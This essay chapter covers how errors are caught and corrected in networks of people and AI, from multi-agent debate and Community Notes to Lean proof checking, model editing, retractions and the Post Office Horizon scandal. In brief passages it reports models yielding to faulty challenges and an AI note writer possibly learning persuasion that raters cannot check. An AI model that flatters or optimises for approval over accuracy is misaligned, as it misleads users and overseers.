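In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues tested whether models also do better when they argue. They had three copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and revise their own. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, one copy alone was right 77 per cent of the time and the debaters 85 per cent, but a majority vote of three copies without debate scored 81 per cent. With so few problems, each figure could easily be off by 4 points, so the experiment could not show how much the arguing had contributed.

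Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li separated the effects of voting and debate in 2025. Across seven benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the gains that others had credited to debate. They also proved that in a simple mathematical model of debate, discussion does not make the average agent more likely to be right.

A simpler calculation than theirs makes the reason clear. Suppose that a share x of the agents is right and that each compares its answer with that of another agent chosen at random. Let s be the chance that a wrong agent switches after meeting a right one, and t the chance that a right agent switches after meeting a wrong one. On average, one round changes the share of right agents by

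$$x(1-x)(s-t)$$

If 60 per cent of agents are right at the start, with s = 0.5 and t = 0.3, the share who are right rises to about 65 per cent. If we swap s and t, it falls to about 55 per cent. When agents respond only to what others think and not to the quality of their reasons, s equals t and debate leaves the share unchanged on average. The students with the cards did well because the right answer has an explanation that wrong answers lack, which makes s much larger than t.

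Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield reported in 2025 that debate among AI models sometimes lowered accuracy, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. The models often abandoned correct answers after reading another model's faulty reasoning, apparently tending to agree with it rather than challenge it.

Users can have the same effect. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged answers that three leading models of the time had given to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases. In 44 per cent the new answer was right, and in 15 per cent a right answer became wrong. The 44 per cent is less reassuring because the challenges to wrong answers pointed towards the right one. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed.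 Newer models may be less easily swayed, but anyone who sets up a debate can measure s and t for its models before relying on it.

Debate looks more promising when the debaters know something the judge does not. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models argued for opposing answers to a question about a story the judge could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. This gave the honest side an advantage, much as the 7 card does.

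### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), is probably the largest working system for challenges of this kind. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A program then uses the ratings to determine whether everyone sees the note beneath the post. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

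At first a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be favourable, so a determined faction could push its own notes through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i with the subscript u is how lenient this rater is. The product measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The program infers these viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, and in practice they line up closely with left and right in politics. The note's own score, i with the subscript n, is what remains after the other terms are accounted for. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if this score was at least 0.40.

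Suppose μ is 0.5, no rater is especially lenient or strict, and raters on the left have viewpoint −1 and those on the right +1.

| Left rates the note | Right rates the note | Note's own score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | just under 0.5 | Yes |
| Helpful | Not helpful | 0 | No |
| Helpful | No ratings | about 0.08 | No |

In the second row, viewpoint explains all the ratings, so the note gets no credit for quality. The third row is less obvious, since every rating was favourable and the note would have passed under the old rule. Its ratings were 0.5 above average, and the program has to divide that 0.5 between the note's quality and its match with the left. The program penalises large values for all these numbers, but penalises the note's own score five times as heavily as its viewpoint. It minimises the total penalty by attributing five-sixths of the 0.5 to viewpoint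 and only a sixth to quality. A note therefore needs support from people who usually disagree to get a high score.

This comes close to a mechanical version of Longino's fourth condition, because no single perspective can impose a note. But Freedman's objection applies here too. Agreement between left and right does not make a note true, and a true note that one side dislikes may never appear. Where accuracy has been studied, the results are good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. We know less about the notes that never appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that these were more than 90 per cent of the total, and that researchers think the system works best on topics with broad consensus.

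### Effects and delays

When Twitter randomly chose which users would see notes on posts, those who saw the notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the posts. Miller and colleagues cite later studies in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, and spread fell by an average of 62 per cent.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that notes prevent the most engagement when they arrive soon after the post or when the post is very popular. If four-fifths of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46 per cent prevents only about 9 per cent of the total. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that among notes that got a verdict, the median time from writing to verdict was about six hours, and a tenth took nearly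 two days. These times exclude how long it takes someone to notice the post and write the note.

### Since AI began writing notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and models both write notes but only people rate them. X adopted this approach that September, and AI's share of the visible notes grew quickly. The Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts were writing between 5 and 10 per cent of each day's visible notes. According to Indicator, an online publication, eight such accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of them in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own AI writer produced 52 per cent. Miller and colleagues, who run the programme, report that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86 per cent since AI writers began.

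It is less clear whether the AI notes are better. In the R Street data, X showed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones, but AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones, but most of the human notes were posted earlier and had collected about twice as many ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI notes on average, though the preference was weakest on the right.

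All three studies measure what raters thought of the notes, which can differ from whether the notes were correct. X's writer uses a model trained on what raters found helpful in the past, so it may also have learned to write convincingly. This training would not correct errors that raters cannot spot.

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. Raters give this reason in about half of their unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 42 per cent for human notes. One AI note correctly stated where a cartoon character came from, but the system that wrote it had missed that the post was a joke. Deciding whether a post deserves a challenge seems to be harder for these systems than finding the facts.

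X's note-writing system responds to raters' criticism in some ways without changing the model's weights. Before the system submits a note, a second model compares the draft with 100 recent notes that raters accepted and 100 that they rejected or that the system withdrew, and blocks the draft if it repeats an identifiable mistake. The system also deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. Deleting them saves volunteers' time, but it also removes some notes before many people have judged them and lowers the number that raters formally reject.

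AI writers have no say in the verdicts on notes, but their record determines how many notes they may submit each day, and that limit can fall. An account whose notes succeed 10 per cent of the time, after subtracting failures, may submit 50 a day, while one at 20 per cent may submit 500.

A newer feature shows more directly whether feedback is adopted. Since February 2026, X's model Grok has drafted "collaborative notes". Volunteers rate these notes and suggest changes, and Grok may then revise them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of such notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely adopted opinions about policy. The notes generally became more helpful, especially after someone challenged the draft's main claim, although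 this finding rests on only 285 revisions. X still showed these notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers rated them. They also mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes, which may have been harder cases.

More AI-written notes do not bring more human judgment. In the R Street data, 72 per cent of AI notes and 80 per cent of human notes had no verdict yet. Miller and colleagues point out that their AI writer produces half of the visible notes while using only 22 per cent of the ratings. They also report that 42 per cent of posts with a visible note have notes only from AI. They take this as a sign that people saw no need to write another, but it could equally mean that nobody else looked closely.

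### How challenges die

A good objection can fail in at least four ways, and a network that fixes one may still suffer from the others.

A challenge may not reach the source of the mistake. Someone who finds a mistake in a paragraph that a colleague pasted from a chatbot can correct the colleague, but the conversation that produced the paragraph may be gone, and the model will produce the same mistake for the next person who asks.

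An objector may have no standing. British sub-postmasters who said the Post Office's accounting software was wrong were accused of theft. A system can also deny standing by design. X's AI writers can submit a note only if they classify the post as misleading, so they cannot defend a post that others have wrongly flagged.

There may be no time to consider an objection, either because the decision comes first or because nobody is free. In June 2026, 54 per cent of the notes on X that were still awaiting a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for display. Adding critics, human or artificial, makes the shortage of time worse unless there are also more people to consider their objections.

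Lastly, the person or company that receives an objection may be able to ignore it without consequence. Wiles had to answer Katz or give up his claim to have proved the theorem. An AI writer on X that keeps submitting bad notes loses most of its daily allowance. A company whose chatbot keeps repeating an error that users have reported may lose nothing unless customers leave or someone sues.

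## How errors are corrected and corrections spread

After someone accepts an objection and changes the answer, the same mistake can remain in many other places. Removing it everywhere takes four steps, which a bug in the proof checker Lean illustrates. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid and relied on a fault in the kernel, the small program inside Lean that checks each step. The developers described what happened in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

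1. Someone detects the error. Kumar's disproof, published on 25 July, was evidence that Lean could accept a false proof.
2. Someone traces it to its source. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction. The cause was the way the kernel handled one kind of definition.
3. Someone repairs the source. The developers published a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.
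4. The repair reaches every copy. Lean's users had to install the new version, and anyone relying on a proof that only the old kernel had checked had a reason to check it again.

Most networks correct errors more slowly, and the corrections often stop partway. An official at the end of the five-link chain from a physics experiment may notice that a wrong figure looks odd, but not know whether the error was in the paper, the database or the summary. If she corrects only her own notes, the next reader will get the same wrong figure.

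### Repair during a long task

In a long task, someone has to repair errors along the way because later steps build on earlier ones. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a thousand steps all succeed is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$$

Voting can help, but the timing of the votes matters a great deal. Suppose three workers each do all thousand steps and then compare their final answers. Each is right 37 per cent of the time, so at least two are right only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than one worker alone. If they vote after every step instead, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them err on it, about three times in a million. The whole task succeeds 99.7 per cent of the time, for the same amount of work plus the voting.

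This assumes that nobody miscounts the votes. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in lectures he gave in 1952, when computer parts failed often. In the published version, von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a reliable machine if every part of it, including the parts that check the others, sometimes fails. His basic device takes three signals, each 0 or 1, and passes on whichever value is in the majority. If each signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a perfect voting element is wrong only when two or three of them are:

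$$3(0.1^2)(0.9) + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Now suppose that the voting element itself outputs the opposite value with probability ε. An error rate of e among the signals then becomes

$$e' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3e^2 - 2e^3)$$

If the machine votes repeatedly, each time on three independent signals from the previous round, the error rate settles at a level that depends on ε.

| How often a voting element fails | Where the error rate settles |
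|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 16% | 37.9% |
| 20% | 50% |

At an error rate of 50 per cent, the signal carries no information. The machine avoids this only if each voting element fails less than one time in six. When signals are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, a perfect vote among three multiplies their small advantage by about 1.5, and errors in the voting element, which occur with probability ε, multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if the product of these factors is more than 1, which requires ε to be below 1/6. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) establishes the exact limit for elements with any odd number of inputs, in circuits where each output feeds only one later element. With five inputs, the limit is about 23 per cent.

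An AI model that picks the best of several answers is one of these unreliable voting elements. An ordinary program that counts identical answers rarely fails, so engineers should use one where they can. But even perfect counting doesn't help much when errors are correlated, as they often are among copies of one model.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Leading reasoning models that tried to write out whole solutions had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

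The system makes each move as follows.

1. A fresh copy of the model receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replies with the next move and the resulting position.
2. An ordinary program discards the reply if it is too long or in the wrong format, because such replies are more often wrong.
3. More copies answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
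4. The winning position becomes the starting point for the next move.

If a reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), then the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With p at 0.999, a required lead of two votes would give the task about a 35 per cent chance of success, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9 per cent. The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Nobody had to trace an error to its source, because wrong replies never got past the step where they arose.

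Few tasks suit this method as well as the puzzle does. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in the prompt, so the experiment tested only whether models can follow a plan. Each step also had exactly one right answer, which made votes easy to count. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle, but their purpose was to study reliability over many steps.

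Errors were not fully independent either. When the researchers allowed long replies, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. If the model had been wrong more often than right on even one of the million steps, more voting would have made the wrong move more likely to win. This is a serious obstacle to using the method on work such as a large legal case, where some steps are bound to be much harder than others.

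### Proof checkers

Even if 999 of a model's 1,000 attempts at a proof fail, a proof checker such as Lean can reject the failures and keep the one that works. Lean also reports the line where an attempt fails, so it often detects an error and traces its source in one step. This makes proof checking the strongest case of error correction in networks that include AI.

Its largest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, from which every finite group is built. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, and no referee read all of it. Mathematicians announced that it was complete in 1983, but one case stayed open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved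 it in more than 1,200 further pages.

In October 2026 Axiom Math released a version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups that Lean had checked from beginning to end. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion used in the 1986 proof. The theorem is still true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

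So for forty years mathematicians had relied on a correct theorem with a faulty proof. They had found the right list despite the errors, which is reassuring about their judgment but casts some doubt on peer review as a way of finding errors in long technical arguments. Similarly, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky discovered, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. He thought the error had lasted because nobody checks the difficult details in a trusted author's work.

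A checker can also help to locate an error that an expert only suspects. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) describes submitting a long proof that no three-by-three magic square has nine different square numbers as its entries. Because earlier attempts at this problem had almost always contained a mistake, a reviewer declined to search for one and advised him to write the proof in Lean. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who had never used Lean, tried this with the help of AI agents but could not complete one step. He had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but he needed the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. (For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.) He has not been able to repair the error.

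AI reviewers can also find errors without a proof checker. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found significant mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. This is useful because a mathematician can confirm a particular mistake once it is pointed out. But a proof may still be wrong even if such a reviewer finds nothing.

Repairing the classification in Lean did not change the 1986 article, which will mislead readers who find it without a correction attached. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, has an errata page on the project's website, but readers have to know that it exists. Corrections spread much better inside a Lean library. Each proof there names the results it uses, so if someone changes a definition, Lean can recheck everything that depends on it and list what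 no longer works. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes a library that also links every entry to the passage it came from in a 7,500-page reference work on geometry. A mathematician who finds an error in a passage can look up which entries to examine.

### What a checker leaves to people

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement is what people had in mind. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

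People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since a valid proof of it may appear to settle a harder question. The definitions behind Axiom's statement of the classification take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no infinite family. He regards the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had left out a real simple group, the statement would have been false and Lean would have rejected any proof of it. But if a definition had accidentally been too broad, Lean could still have accepted the proof.

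OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, ran into a problem of this kind. In autumn 2026 the company gave a committee of five experts a proof, checked by the computer program Lean, that the quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee withheld the proof from the public while it examined what the proof established. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Checking the original theorem in Lean had not been enough to show that the proof was good.

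The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean can list the theorems used in a proof, but it cannot show who first thought of the construction, or whether a model learned it from a paper that is not cited in the proof. People who know the field have to determine that. When the committee later released the rest of OpenAI's material, it marked each item as unassessed and included the problems it already knew of, so that readers would see the doubts along with the results.

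The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was easier to check. Levent Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which he had written with Claude, along with a four-page note. Within about a day, two Lean organisations certified both the statement and the proof, although no human-readable version existed. They could be confident about the statement partly because experts had written it for Mathlib years earlier. According to Fukui, even this statement had once needed repair. An early version depended on the value Lean assigns to a function at a point where mathematicians leave it undefined. If that value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the actual hypothesis.

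The checker can also have faults, as the Collatz case showed. In September the security firm Trail of Bits used another flaw to produce a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one, which amounted to trusting more of Lean's software than usual. Running several independently written checkers, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis, reduces the risk further, because a false proof would have to get past all of them.

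### Retracted papers

Outside mathematics, correcting an error often means publishing a notice and hoping that readers see it. When a journal retracts a paper, someone has usually found the fault and traced it, and the journal has marked its own copy. But the journal cannot change the copies on people's computers or the later papers that rely on the result.

In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider studied citations of 7,813 retracted papers in biomedicine. They found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after its retraction, and only 5.4 per cent of those passages acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing papers were presumably finished before the notice appeared. But such delays cannot explain an earlier case that Schneider examined with other colleagues, a clinical trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease that a journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data.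 Over the following 11 years, 96 per cent of the citations they could analyse did not mention the retraction. An author who takes a reference from another paper, or from a file downloaded years ago, may never see the notice.

Models can pass on retracted findings too. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had attracted other serious concerns. They asked 30 times about each paper, and none of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also asked whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true, and about two-thirds of the replies were positive. Some of those replies may have been right, since a retracted paper can contain true statements. The model had no web access, and a newer model that looks up each paper should do better if the copy it finds carries the retraction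 notice.

### Facts in a model's weights

An editor can change a false sentence in an encyclopedia, record the reason and keep the old version for comparison, and everyone who opens the page afterwards sees the new text. A false claim is harder to correct in a model because training spreads what the model learns over a great many weights, which also help to produce other facts. The claim may also have come from thousands of documents, so deleting one of them would change little.

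Researchers have nevertheless tried to edit facts directly in language models. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues scrambled a model's internal representation of a name, then restored the original activity one place at a time to see which places brought back the right answer. By changing the weights in one such place, they got a model to locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A year later Peter Hase and colleagues found that the places this method identifies hardly predict which layer is best to edit. Tracing a fact in a model may therefore help little in correcting it, whereas an encyclopedia editor can correct an error where it is found.

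An edit may also fail to change the facts that follow from it. If an editor changes who the British prime minister is, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change as well. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested edited models on such questions. The models could recall more than 90 per cent of the new facts when asked directly, but correctly answered fewer than 10 per cent of the questions that combined a new fact with others. Before the edits, the model had correctly answered about 43 per cent of the corresponding questions about the old facts. A model may also be able to use a correction in only one direction. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

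Better editing methods and larger models may have reduced these problems. A simpler solution is to leave the weights alone and put the correction in an archive that the model reads before answering. Zhong and colleagues got much better results by storing the new facts outside the model and having it check its answers against them. The correction then has a location again, and people can inspect it. But it works only if the scaffold retrieves it, and the same model in another company's scaffold will still give the old answer.

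Models have one advantage at the last of the four steps. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for millions of users at once, which no publisher can do with printed books. The developer can't replace copies whose weights people have downloaded, though, and replacing a model doesn't correct the answers that users have already copied into reports and web pages, where the next model may learn from them.

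### Archives full of model output

When models learn from text that other models wrote, rare knowledge is likely to disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand texts, and a model writes a thousand new texts in which each fact appears about as often as before. The chance that none of the new texts contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the fact is missing, a model that learns only from the new texts cannot recover it. A fact that appears in one of every ten texts will almost certainly survive.

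In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed a more extreme version of this, which they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data, the models deteriorated much less.

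Throwing the original text away is a strange thing to do, and archives seldom work like that. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked in 2024 what happens if new text joins the old instead of replacing it. They analysed a simple statistical model in which every generation adds the same amount of data. If each generation learns only from the one before, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the second batch is only half of the total when it arrives, so its random errors have half the weight and add a quarter as much to the average squared error. The third adds a ninth, and so on. The total, relative to the first generation's error, stays below

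$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

Their experiments with language models and image generators also showed no collapse when the data accumulated. The same year, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion from a mathematical model, in which even a small fixed share of artificial data can eventually stop a larger training set from producing a better model. The two results are compatible, because an error can stay within a limit without continuing to shrink. Which result matters more depends on whether we worry about models getting worse or about progress slowing down.

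Text written by models can improve later models if a reliable checker selects it. A model's proof that the proof checker Lean has accepted is as sound as one written by a person, and a program that passes thorough tests is useful whoever wrote it. The checker adds information the model did not have, namely which of its attempts succeeded. Selection can still reduce variety if the model always finds the same kind of proof, so human work is worth keeping in the archive too.

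Most writing has no such checker, and we can infer little from these results about particular false claims. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' limit applies to random errors, which partly cancel out as data accumulate. If a thousand web pages have copied a false claim from one another, their errors don't cancel out, and if only ten pages carry the correction, a model trained on all of them may well learn the false version.

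## What institutions must provide before a network is relied on

In 2000 the British Post Office began prosecuting the people who ran its branches on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches as small businesses, had to cover any shortfall Horizon reported with their own money. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of their experiences, The Independent reported.

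Horizon was part of a network of shopkeepers, engineers, investigators, lawyers and transaction records, although it contained no AI. Courts relied on this network's claim that a particular person had taken a particular sum.

### Where someone could have stopped the errors

Part of the mistake was statistical. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce one account a month and the computer gets 9,999 out of every 10,000 right. It will still report about 14 false shortfalls a year. In the 11 years before 1999 there were only 90 convictions, or about eight a year. If eight real thefts a year also show up as shortfalls, the computer is to blame for

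$$\frac{14.4}{14.4 + 8.2} \approx 64\%$$

of them. The reliability figure is invented, but it shows why a court needs to know how often an unexplained shortfall is the computer's fault, which can be very different from how often the computer is wrong. The annual number of convictions rose more than sixfold after 1999. The Post Office could take this as a sign that Horizon was catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed, but its investigators seldom established where the money had gone.

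The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that it may not have been, the prosecution must prove that it was. Until 2000, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer's statements could be used as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change. According to Law Gazette, the Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail simply because the evidence did not meet technical requirements.

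In practice, a subpostmaster had to find a fault in Horizon using records that Fujitsu held. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. When the Post Office sued him, he could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. In 2007 the court ordered him to repay about £26,000, and the Post Office's costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

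Challenges failed partly because the Post Office kept complainants apart. Its helpline told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. Suppose a complaint like Castleton's is twice as likely if Horizon is faulty as if it is sound. One complaint then doubles the odds of a fault, and ten independent complaints multiply them by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Ten investigators could each reasonably dismiss the one complaint they saw, even though it would be unreasonable to dismiss all ten together. Subpostmasters also had to declare their accounts correct to keep trading, and Horizon gave them no way to record a dispute. Anyone who signed disputed accounts to keep the shop open had then committed false accounting.

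Corrections did not reach the people who needed them. In 2010 staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a fault in Horizon that had affected dozens of branches. They noted that branches might lose confidence in the system if they heard about the fault, and that it could affect court cases. That autumn a jury convicted the subpostmistress Seema Misra, who went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told courts about faults he knew of. Clarke's advice did not reach the people already convicted until 2020.

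### Where the case stood in 2026

A High Court judge found in 2019 that Horizon's faults could cause false shortfalls, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024. This correction was incomplete. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, with the Post Office's help, and that campaigners were still waiting for it to review the cases. By March 2026, the defendant in the first appeal involving Capture, an earlier accounting program, had also died. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish's complaint that month that the Post Office was opposing the appeal after spending more than £100 million of public money on defending Horizon.

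Williams published the first volume of his report in July 2025. A year later, he wrote that the other five volumes would appear together and that he was "some months away" from finishing (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The law requires him to warn everyone he intends to criticise and to consider their replies. This process gives the Post Office's managers a better hearing than many subpostmasters had, but it is slow. The police are waiting for the report before they recommend any charges, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026).

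The presumption about computers was also still in place in mid-2026. Baroness Chakrabarti had proposed requiring prosecutors to give a reasonable demonstration that their software is reliable, as Parallel Parliament records. She withdrew the amendment in March, after the government offered to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), dated 29 June, covers matters from arrest warrants to internet domain names but does not mention computer evidence.

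Ministers of both main parties had defended the presumption in almost the same words, saying that nearly every criminal case now involves computers, so changing it could delay them all (Parallel Parliament). Delay is a real concern, but a narrower rule would reduce it. The Ministry of Justice suggests that the rule cover software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. PROBabLE Futures (2025) proposes that prosecutors bear the burden of proof and that courts look harder at more complex systems. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their courts have not ground to a halt (Westminster Brief). This is encouraging, though courts may not fully enforce strict rules.

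### Eight conditions

Checking an output is worthwhile if

$$p \, d \, L > c$$

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the share of errors that the check catches, L is the loss from acting on an error, and c is the cost of the check. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* reports more than £1.2 billion in redress to 9,100 people, or about £130,000 each. If only one accusation in twenty had been false, and a check caught 80 per cent of those, it would have been worth paying about £5,200 to check each accusation. But for years the subpostmasters bore the loss, so to the Post Office a check looked like an expense with no benefit.

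The conditions below are for networks whose mistakes can do serious harm. Nobody needs all of them to ask a chatbot for a recipe.

1. **A named party answers for the whole network.** The Post Office could refer questions about the software to Fujitsu, which did not bring the prosecutions. When nobody answers for the whole, every member can do its own job acceptably while the result ruins someone. A party that accepts this liability will want to vet every member, which may shut out small suppliers and volunteers.

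2. **Records allow an outsider to trace an output to its source.** Fujitsu did keep detailed records, but its contract limited how many requests for them the Post Office could make each year without paying more. Records therefore help only if the person an output harms can get them. They take up storage, and they also create a store of private information that others may misuse.

3. **Checkers do not depend on those they check.** The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and its expert worked for the supplier. An independent checker has less reason to overlook a fault, but will usually know less about the system and take longer.

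4. **Anyone affected can raise a challenge, and someone has a duty to answer it.** The answer should give reasons, and whoever gives it should be able to see similar complaints. This turns Longino's demand for uptake into an obligation. If one complaint in twenty is justified, the institution will have to investigate about twenty to find each fault.

5. **Someone can halt the network and reverse what it has done.** US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent. But halting is easier than reversing, and nobody can give back a year in prison, so steps that cannot be undone should come last and only after a delay. Every false alarm interrupts useful work, and an attacker may cause one on purpose.

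6. **Everyone who relied on an error hears about the correction.** An institution that sends out a result must know where it went, or it cannot tell the courts, employers and other departments that acted on it. Keeping such a list is tedious, and people who get a notice about every misprint will stop reading them.

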